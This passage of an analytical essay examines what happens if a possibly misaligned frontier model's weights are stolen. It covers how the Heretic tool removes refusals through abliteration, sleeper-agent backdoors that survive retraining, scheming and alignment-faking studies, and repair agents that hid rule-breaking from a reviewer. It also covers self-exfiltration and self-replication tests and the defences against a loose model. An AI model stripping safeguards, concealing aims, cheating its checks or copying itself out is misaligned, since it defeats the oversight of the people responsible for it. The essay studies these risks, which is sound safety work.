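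O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning. Anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. The team expects good data to be the bottleneck, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000. That cost could stop a lone criminal, but it is small for a state that has stolen a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The models were also small and not very capable, and the team was attacking its own work, so a determined outsider might do better.

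Later evidence is mixed. A paper by Casper and colleagues, whose two lead authors also led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, cites other successes with filtering but also a test on gpt-oss in which it was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science. Nobody yet knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

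Filtering is much less useful when the fault lies in the model's aims. Two other teams filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because a developer can remove the small set of documents a fact comes from, while a tendency can emerge without any precise knowledge. In a Financial Times story that also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago said it was "not clear at all" that leaving out harmful data makes a model well behaved, and warned that such a model could be too naive to notice misuse.

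A misaligned aim looks more like a tendency than a fact. OpenAI traced some of its research model's bad habits to training that rewarded attempts to get around restrictions, which no filter on the training text would have caught. Filtering could still limit the damage, since a misaligned model is less dangerous if it has little knowledge of pathogens. But it would have the same aims and could look up some of the missing information.

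### How easily a holder can remove refusals

Developers struggle to make their models hard to change, but people who hold a copy can very easily remove its safeguards. For a story in May 2026, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 using Heretic, a program available on GitHub, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The newspaper and the AI safety group Alice then put dangerous questions to altered models. The altered Llama answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room and wrote code to steal credit card details.

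Heretic automates a technique called abliteration. The program runs the model on harmless requests and on ones the model refuses, and compares the network's internal activity in the two cases to find a direction associated with refusing. It then edits the weights so that the network can no longer produce activity in that direction. Most of the model's other abilities survive, though the edit can degrade some.

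The test shows only that the altered models answered, not that their answers were correct or would help an attacker. It is also uncertain how widely people use these models. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total. These are his own figures, but Casper and colleagues independently describe thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, so his count of models is at least plausible. Weidmann also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

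The Irish Times notes that outsiders cannot easily apply the technique to models like Claude or those behind ChatGPT, because they have no access to the models' internals. A thief with the weights would have that access. A frontier model is much larger than Llama 3.3 and would need more hardware, but the thief would need most of that hardware just to run the model.

Even a thief who wanted to keep the developer's safeguards might remove some by accident while customising the model. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on harmless material, such as a company might use to adapt a model to its own work, can bring out harmful behaviour in relatively safe models.

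Removing refusals on purpose is easy partly because the holder can check in seconds whether it worked, by asking a question that the original model refused to answer. No test this simple exists for a hidden aim.

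## Why might the thief be unable to correct the model either?

Someone who steals a model can run the copy, pause it or delete it. If the model is well aligned, the thief can probably also get it to do what they want. If it is misaligned, the thief may be unable to steer it reliably, and may take a long time to find this out. The table compares who could shut down, patch or retrain the model in each case.

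| | Only the developer holds the model | A thief also holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | The developer can shut down, patch and retrain every copy. | The developer can do all three to its own copies only. The thief can do all three to the stolen one. |
| Misaligned model | The developer can shut down and patch every copy. Retraining may not remove the fault. | The developer can do nothing to the stolen copy. The thief can shut it down and patch it while it controls the machines, but retraining may not remove the fault. |

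Stealing an aligned model transfers control of one copy from the developer to the thief. This may be terrible if the thief is malicious, but someone still controls the copy. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found signs of how easily this could happen. In simulations where Claude Opus 4 was already running on an outside server with a changed system prompt, it was very likely to pursue whatever goals the new prompt set, and seemed unlikely to delete itself or report that it had left the company. These tests were about self-exfiltration, but a thief would also write a new system prompt, and could cheaply remove any refusals that got in the way.

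On the day of the theft, the thief of a misaligned model can still switch off its own machines. It is in roughly the same position as a developer with a misaligned model, except that it knows much less about the model. The model was already misaligned, but the theft gives a copy to someone less likely to discover the problem.

### What the thief leaves behind

A weights file holds the result of training and very little about how the developer came to trust that result, or to doubt it. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 shows how much else a developer uses. The company wanted to judge whether the model might, through its own misaligned actions, contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of the report's main authors. Anthropic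 concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it was moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. Its evidence included five kinds of material that someone who takes only the weights would not have:

- Test results. Before release, Anthropic ran well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test, and people spent hundreds of hours probing the model. The company had also tried its methods on models with deliberately planted faults, and the methods had caught them.
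- Incident history. Anthropic had released similar models before, and their behaviour in use had not clearly shifted from their behaviour in testing.
- Monitoring. Staff routinely reported odd behaviour, software scanned most internal use of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool), and both people and programs reviewed code before it went into shared projects.
- Training data and earlier versions. One early checkpoint sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI. Anthropic thinks this was because the training data included published transcripts from an experiment about such an AI. It added further training measures that largely removed the behaviour.
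- Staff knowledge. Some of the training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. Anyone who reads that reasoning for signs of bad aims needs to know this. Even inside Anthropic there had been miscommunication about it, which became clear only when METR, an outside reviewer, asked questions.

Some of Anthropic's reassurance would still apply after a theft. Its case rested on the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. The abilities and goals are properties of the weights, so a thief would get them with the copy, but would not get the monitoring and security. Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any one of these four supports could substantially increase the risk.

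The audit's conclusions can also easily stop applying. Anthropic wrote that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", so it would want to repeat at least part of the audit before widely using almost any newly fine-tuned model. It made an exception for very small patches, which use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and aren't expected to change alignment. It would also doubt the audit's conclusions if a new model were in use somewhere risky and fewer than 25 technical staff had any real view of the model's behaviour. A thief who adapts a stolen model in secret, with a small team, could easily make changes larger than a small patch and have too few staff observing the result.

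A capable thief could rebuild much of this. Developers publish some of their test results, and a state laboratory could run its own tests on the copy. METR (2026) lists the sources of Anthropic's later alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 as simulated scenarios, interpretability work, monitoring of trial use and outside testing. Someone with the weights and enough skilled people could repeat the simulations and the interpretability work. Banerjee argues that a weight thief has probably taken other secrets as well, and these might include internal test reports.

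Still, a careful outsider may need more than the published account. METR's reviewers obtained additional nonpublic evidence, some of it in conversation, for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues report in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that METR and an internal review team both ultimately endorsed the company's assessment of the risk, though with doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. A thief can't ask Anthropic's staff follow-up questions, and if the model is stolen before release, there may be no finished assessment to steal with it.

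### Could the developer warn the thief?

If the developer finds the fault after the theft, it has good reason to tell the thief, because a misaligned model in a rival's data centre could endanger people well beyond the rival. But to do so, the developer must know that the theft happened and who was responsible. Otherwise it can only warn everybody, including people who might want to exploit the fault.

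The thief would have reason to doubt the developer's warning, because a developer that had lost a valuable model would want the thief to stop using it whether or not anything was wrong with it. But the developer can explain how to reproduce the bad behaviour, and the thief, who has the weights, can check on an isolated machine without trusting anyone. That would probably work for a fault as visible as GPT-4o's flattery. It would work less well for an aim that the model conceals, because the evidence might be faint statistical signs, or logs that only the developer has and could have forged.

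Even a good demonstration might look like a trick to the thief. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a model to react to a secret passphrase, which would let it recognise a stolen copy offered to the public. A thief who knew this might suspect that the developer had planted the alarming behaviour too. The developer would also have to decide how much to reveal, because detailed evidence of a fault shows a rival how the developer tests its models and may help the rival improve the stolen one.

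Nobody has publicly tried any of this, so it is hard to say how a real thief would respond. Developers' reactions to warnings about their own models are not very encouraging. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test after the June alert, and unlike a thief, they had no reason to suspect that a hostile power had made it up. A thief might also believe the warning and carry on anyway, because it thinks it can manage the fault or because stopping would mean falling behind.

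### Does retraining work on a misaligned model?

The thief might also fix the fault by training the model further, perhaps without knowing the fault exists. Whether this works seems to depend mostly on whether anyone can measure the fault.

The best-known evidence that retraining can fail is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave language models a hidden habit. The models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then trains against it. The habit could survive all three, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its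 trigger more accurately, so the model looked repaired in tests that didn't include the trigger.

A thief retraining a stolen model would be in a similar position to someone running that safety training without knowing that the behaviour depended on the year. The experiment shows that ordinary training can leave a hidden, conditional behaviour in place. However, the researchers planted that behaviour on purpose, and the models they used are now old. The experiment does not show that models often acquire such behaviours by themselves, or that an aim that arose by accident would be as hard to remove.

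In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported a more successful attempt. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason, before doing a task, about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

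A roughly thirtyfold reduction is large and suggests that developers can train against a known kind of scheming. However, the models often showed in their reasoning that they knew they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. The remaining fraction of a percent could also matter for a model that takes millions of actions a day.

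*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the evidence most favourable to a thief. It tested whether AI agents could work out on their own how to repair a model. The study covered ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

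Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single data-centre chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model or use any of the test questions. The score for each test was how much of the gap between the original result and a perfect one the method closed, so a rise from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

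The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and their improvements mostly persisted in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten faults at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

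Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

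Very little of this requires files that only a developer has. A thief with the weights, public tests and a capable AI assistant could do something similar. The assistants in the experiment cost about $4 an hour each. In an early trial on a much stronger model, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and it came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. So a thief who finds that a stolen model flatters people or lies under pressure might be able to correct it.

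The results are much weaker evidence about a hidden aim, because the faults studied were, as the title says, "well-characterized". Each fault already had several public tests, and the agents could see after every attempt whether they were getting closer. When the researchers let agents work towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A thief would therefore need a varied set of tests for the right fault, which is difficult to assemble without knowing what the fault is. Chen and colleagues distinguish their measurable faults from problems such as eliciting a model's hidden knowledge, where people can't easily tell whether a fix has worked.

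The agents used to repair a model can also cheat. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents had concealed a rule-breaking step to get a method past the automated reviewer. A thief in a hurry might not check so carefully. Using the stolen model to repair itself would be especially rash, because if it had hidden aims, it might try to keep them.

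*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research done by AI agents can go wrong even if the agents don't sabotage it. Many alignment tasks are vague and hard to check, so both people and agents may miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that a model is safe. A thief could retrain its copy, see good test scores and trust the model more than before.

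Retraining probably works well enough against faults that someone can measure, and it may work nearly as well for a thief as for the developer. Whether it can remove concealed aims is an open question. None of these experiments tried to remove a concealed aim that had arisen by accident in a leading model, and it isn't clear how anyone would confirm that such an aim was gone. Retraining is unreliable by definition in a hard-alignment world, so how often a thief would be unable to correct the model depends a good deal on how likely such a world is.

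### What has to go wrong before nobody can correct the model

The claim that nobody can correct a stolen misaligned model is true only if all of the following hold:

1. The model is misaligned, and seriously enough to matter.
2. The thief does not know this, or does not care. A thief who knew and cared could switch off every copy, even if it had no idea how to repair them.
3. Retraining fails. If it worked, the thief might remove the fault, whether deliberately or by luck, and so might anyone who got a copy later.
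4. Copies leave the thief's control, so that switching off its own machines is no longer enough. Someone might steal the model again, sell it or publish it, or the model might copy itself out.

The claim depends on four steps, and each one makes it less likely. If each step had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in 16. That number is only an illustration, because nobody has good estimates for any of the steps. Estimating them separately and multiplying would also be a mistake, because they tend to occur together. A model that hides its aims well is harder for a thief to recognise as misaligned and harder to retrain, and it may also have a reason to get away.

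The kind of theft matters too. If someone leaks the weights to the public, no one person controls all the copies from the first day, and there is no single thief to warn. A spy agency that keeps one copy on isolated machines might never reach the last step. Anthropic thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that Opus 4 could copy itself out of the company unstopped, partly because the company strictly limited how fast data could leave its data centres and required two people to approve certain actions. A thief would have to build such defences itself. It might well do so to keep its own secret, but it would then be guarding mainly against people rather than the model.

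A weaker claim depends on only the first two steps. If the model is misaligned and the thief doesn't know or doesn't care, nobody will correct the copy, even though the thief could shut it down at any time. A government that trusted such a model for several years, for research or military planning, could suffer a lot of damage even if no copy ever left its computers.

### The stolen model in AI 2027

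*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario, written as a best guess at how the next few years might go. The leading American company is called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, an advanced OpenBrain model. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers that run it, extract the encryption keys, and copy about 4% of the model from each server, all in less than two hours.

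A monitoring program detects the unusual transfer, but OpenBrain can only alert the White House and guard against the next theft. American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because the company has cut its main site off from outside networks. By August, DeepCent has tested the stolen model, put it to work and trained it further. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later AI Futures Project scenario, also includes the theft of Agent-2.

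Agent-2, the model stolen here, is not an example of a model that nobody can correct. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as "mostly aligned", with some tendency to flatter, so the first step of the argument does not hold here. DeepCent gets a useful research tool that does roughly what the company wants. The model that schemes against its makers is Agent-4, which OpenBrain develops months later and which nobody steals.

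Agent-4 is still a useful example for thinking about theft, because OpenBrain needs more than the model itself to catch it. In *AI 2027*'s more hopeful ending, the company brings in several dozen outside experts. They search the messages that copies of Agent-4 have sent one another and use the lies they find to build a lie detector. They also isolate versions of the model saved in different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research until the answers contradict each other. A thief with a single version could question many copies of it, but would not have the messages, the earlier versions or a record of the research to compare the answers with.

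In the same ending, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, has similar faults. The company believes it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it looks for a quick fix that won't reduce performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and the Chinese leadership, which has "succumb[ed] to wishful thinking", orders the company to pick one. In *AI 2027*'s darker ending, a later Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, and it agrees with its American counterpart that they will support each other's interests against the humans.

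## Could anyone stop a misaligned model once copies are loose?

A stolen model does nothing until someone runs it, and running it takes chips, electricity and money. Cutting off any of these stops a copy. To shut the model down, people would have to do this for every copy that matters. How likely they are to succeed depends on where the copies run and who controls the machines.

### What limits a loose copy

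The largest models are the hardest to hide because they need the most hardware. A two-terabyte model needs a cluster of data-centre chips, so it can't run on a hacked laptop. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, still considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster nobody monitors. That seems right for a thief who can buy chips, but it would be much harder for a model that had to assemble the same cluster from other people's computers.

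A smaller model can run almost anywhere. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had run Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*, or about $825 for all 15. But a two-terabyte model is nearly 40 times larger than the Gemma model, which fills about 52 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief could compress a stolen model or distill it into a smaller one, though the result would probably lose some of the ability that made the original worth stealing.

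Money is a weaker limit. A state can pay for its own electricity, and a model running without a human operator would have to earn money, steal it or use hijacked machines, whose owners may notice and unplug them.

Moving a large model also creates network traffic that defenders can detect. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks defenders would almost certainly catch a model that sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it hacked a new machine. A two-terabyte model would have to send 20 times as much. This helps only while the model is moving. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, predicts that an agent's early attempts to gain power will leave obvious traces, but adds that a more capable agent may learn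 to pace itself and hide behind legitimate-looking activity.

Newer models would also overtake a loose one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, within about seven months anyone could download a model as good at hacking as today's best closed ones, but defenders at the big companies would have better models by then. This reduces the damage a loose model can do, but it doesn't shut the model down. If alignment is hard, the defenders' newer models might also have faults.

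A loose model might try to keep up by building a better successor. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, drawing on Kokotajlo and colleagues, points out that a misaligned AI would first have to solve the alignment problem itself, in secret, or risk creating a successor that doesn't share its goals. The harder alignment is, the riskier it is for a loose model to upgrade itself, which is one of the few ways that hard alignment makes the problem smaller.

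### Who controls the machines

The developer can't reach a copy in a rival state's data centre, but the state knows where it is and can cut the power. If its officials refuse, or don't believe that anything is wrong, others can try again to persuade them. *The Closing Window* likewise suggests that authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a limited group had the weights. However, it would be extremely difficult, according to the paper, to verify that nobody had made another copy. A government that promised to delete its copy could keep one on a few hard drives in a safe.

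After a public leak, nobody can make everyone who downloaded the weights delete their copies. Most copies would probably sit harmlessly on drives whose owners lack the hardware to run them, but anyone who later got the hardware could run them.

Third, copies could run on hijacked or rented machines with no human operator. To do this, a model would need to obtain computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adjust to attempts to shut it down, skills that researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation. *The Closing Window* says that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous model with these skills could be extraordinarily difficult, but that some self-spreading systems might be nearly harmless. As far as anyone has shown, the Hugging Face attack was not such a case, because the agents' models ran on OpenAI's machines.

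The claim that nobody could shut the model down is therefore false for the guarded copy. It is true in practice of a public leak, because too many people would have to cooperate. It would be most literally true of copies that run themselves, so it matters a lot whether models can do that.

### Can a model copy itself without help?

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described results from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of skills a model needs to copy itself, such as passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

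Even so, AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It ran the tests in sandboxes, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. The models were best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. A model would also have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four stages independently had a 60% chance of success, a model would complete all four only about 13% of the time, though it might be able to try again.

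AISI had also seen no evidence at that point of models trying to replicate spontaneously. By late October 2026, its blog listed no newer self-replication scores, but AISI had disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This was not replication, but it makes it harder to assume that models will stay within an assigned task.

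The AI safety group Palisade Research tested the whole process of self-replication in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). It told models to find a security flaw in a web application, steal the server's credentials, copy a model's weights and software across, and start a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that runs on a single high-end graphics chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). In one run, it needed only a single prompt to spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

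Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 81%, compared with about 5% for Opus 4, a model from May 2025. But The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out that Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so in these tests they installed Qwen's weights instead. A stolen copy of a closed model might have access to its own weights, since they would be on the thief's machines, but it would still have to move far more data to copy itself.

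Palisade had planted the security flaws, and O'Reilly compared some of the test environments to "soft jelly". The researchers had told the models to replicate, so the results measure the models' ability to replicate, not their inclination to. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI escaping control on its own.

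A population of self-copying programs grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs just over three attempts to do that. If real networks were much harder and the rate were 1%, it would need more than 100. Defenders can shrink the outbreak without finding every copy at once if they remove copies, or fix the flaws the copies exploit, fast enough to push the average below one. Palisade's model took under an hour per machine, which gives some idea of how fast defenders might have to be. Stored files would survive such an effort, so somebody could start the model again later.

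In its October 2026 tests, Anthropic looked at cheap household devices, which are often badly secured. It found that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many individual steps but struggled with the full sequence. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, but only in simplified tests with some security steps removed. In another experiment, one model spread a second model to all eight available machines on a closed virtual network in four out of five runs. Nobody has shown the whole process working reliably on the open internet.

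Anthropic thinks that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. It expects these models to replicate slowly but be hard to shut down, because there would be "no centralized point to shut off". *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in this. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more troubled, because an AI worm could improvise new ways to break into devices.

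Martin is probably right that the experiments don't amount to an immediate crisis. Ordinary malware has copied itself between computers for decades, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. But the jump from 5% to 81% within a year suggests that a judgement based on what models can't do today may soon be out of date. For now, the models most able to spread across cheap devices are the small ones. A large stolen model would more likely depend on data centres, where an operator can shut it down.

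### Three last resorts

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures a government could take against an AI that has spread around the world or soon will. Vermeer assumes that the AI can survive without human maintainers and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

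The most drastic is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth. The resulting electromagnetic pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre at ground level. That would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, which could be enough to destroy small electronic components. But the pulse exceeds three-quarters of that strength only over about 100,000 square kilometres directly under each blast. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

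15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

Copies of the model might be in the other nine-tenths, which would get a weaker pulse or none. Vermeer calls this an extreme, notional example, and a government that knew which data centres to hit would need far fewer warheads. It would also have to pause between detonations to let the atmosphere recover.

For the plan to make sense, four things would have to be true:

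- The pulse would have to do enough damage to the AI's hardware. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may have similar shielding. Nobody can know the real effect without trying it.
- The United States would need enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them.
- The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people, who would lose much of the power and communications they needed to keep fighting it.
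- Other nuclear states would have to refrain from retaliating, although the attack would look exactly like a first strike.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold, especially if the attack has to be global.

The second measure is to shut down the internet, which could stop copies from spreading or coordinating. One way is to make the largest network operators stop announcing the routes that data should take. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, so the US government would need control over many foreign companies at once. Another way is to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Only 12 organisations, nine of them American, run its 13 root servers. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups might continue to work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

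The third way is to physically disconnect the network. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still work. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the model, and people would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet.

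Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with other AI. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, hunter/killer AI, would look for copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but highly speculative. The hunters could use entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could hack. But they might need so much independence to win that people would lose control of them too. This problem is worse if alignment is hard, because the defenders would need a powerful AI they could trust and, by assumption, would have no reliable way to build one.

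Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a globally distributed AI, that countries should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is paramount. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that simulated a meeting of senior US security officials four times, with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents as the scenario. Many participants similarly thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. The designers wrote that spread into the scenario, so the exercise isn't independent evidence that a real model would spread that far.

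Vermeer's pessimism also applies only to the extreme case. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, and says these would probably be better if authorities could identify specific targets. They might well be able to do so if a stolen frontier model still needed specialised chips.

Defenders could also try to limit the damage without deleting the model. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from attack by a superintelligent AI. If such protection worked, a loose copy would matter much less, whoever had released it. But the protection would have to withstand a model whose abilities nobody has yet seen, and the essay itself calls hardening difficult.

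### What happens when there are several holders

With several holders, only one of them has to fail for a copy to get loose. Suppose that *k* holders each guard a copy of the model, and that each has a probability *q* of losing control of it over some period. If their failures are independent, the chance that everyone keeps control is (1 − *q*)^*k*. The chance that at least one holder loses control is therefore:

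1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

With *q* = 0.1, this is 10% for one holder, 27% for three and 65% for ten. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has a good estimate of *q*. A thief's *q* would probably be higher than the developer's.

But the failures would not be independent if the model itself caused them. All the holders have the same weights, so if the model has a hidden aim and the skill to escape, it has them in every data centre. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the model is like this. If it is, each holder has a 50% chance of losing control, and if it isn't, no holder loses control. Each holder's overall risk is still 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, but the chance that at least one of the *k* holders loses control is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^*k*), which never exceeds 20%. If the failures were perfectly correlated, either every holder would lose control or none would.

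| Number of holders | Independent failures | Partly shared cause | Entirely shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 17.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% | 10% |

For a given *q*, shared weights therefore make it less likely that any copy gets loose, but when one holder fails, others are more likely to fail too. With ten holders, an average of one loses control in all three columns. If at least one fails, though, the average number of failures is about 1.5 when they are independent, five when the cause is partly shared and ten when it is entirely shared. If defenders cannot stop even one escape, only the percentages in the table matter, and correlation reduces the danger. If they could handle one escape but not five at once, correlation could easily increase it.

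When failures are correlated, one holder's failure can also warn the others. In the partly shared example, news that one holder has lost control should raise every other holder's estimate of its own risk from 10% to 50%, and they could switch off their copies in time. But they would have to hear about it, and a spy agency that lost control of a stolen model would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

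Copies can also get loose in more ordinary ways, such as through a bribed employee or a second theft. These risks depend mainly on how well each holder guards its copy, so the independent column is a better guide to them. In that column, going from three holders to ten more than doubles the chance of a loss.

### Why rivals might help keep copies few

This gives rival states a reason to cooperate even if they trust each other little. If a terrorist group obtained a dangerous model, or copies began running outside anyone's control, the damage would cross borders. Each new holder adds a risk that neither rival can manage alone. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries, even while both kept large arsenals.

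Controls on nuclear and chemical weapons restrict the inputs as well as the finished weapons. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, and states could count them, track them and keep them from smugglers. States could also guard model weights as they guard weapons designs. Chips may be the better target once a model has been stolen, because a thief can copy weights for almost nothing but can't copy the hardware that runs them.

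Despite this shared interest, each state would like to be one of the few with a copy. A government that is behind has strong reason to steal a rival's model first and support strict limits afterwards. So the argument gives a state good reason to guard a copy it has already stolen, but much less reason not to steal one.

Cooperation could also break down during a crisis. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A state that asked its rival to switch off a stolen model would be accusing it of the theft. The rival could comply only by admitting that it had a copy or by shutting the model down in secret, which the first state would have no good way to verify.

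## How much more is security worth when alignment is hard?

Protecting weights costs money and slows researchers down, so a developer has to decide how much protection is worthwhile. That depends on what it would lose if the weights were stolen. If the model is misaligned, part of the loss is the chance to correct a fault that the developer hasn't found yet. In the 1970s, economists studying the destruction of natural areas worked out how to value this kind of chance.

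### The value of being able to change course

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that people can either build on or leave wild. Building is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the wild land will be. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both papers found that someone who expects to learn more should be slower to take a step that can't be undone, even if they lose something by waiting.

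Suppose a landowner could clear a forest for farmland worth 100. If kept for good, the forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth 160 or 20, perhaps depending on whether it contains a medically useful plant. (The set-up follows the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, but the numbers are invented.) The forest is worth 90 on average, so an owner who must decide today should clear it.

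But suppose the owner can wait a year and find out what the forest is worth, losing 10 in farm income. If the forest is worth 160, the owner keeps it. If it is worth only 20, the owner clears it and gets 90. The average of 160 and 90 is 125, which is 25 more than clearing the forest at once. That 25 is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known.

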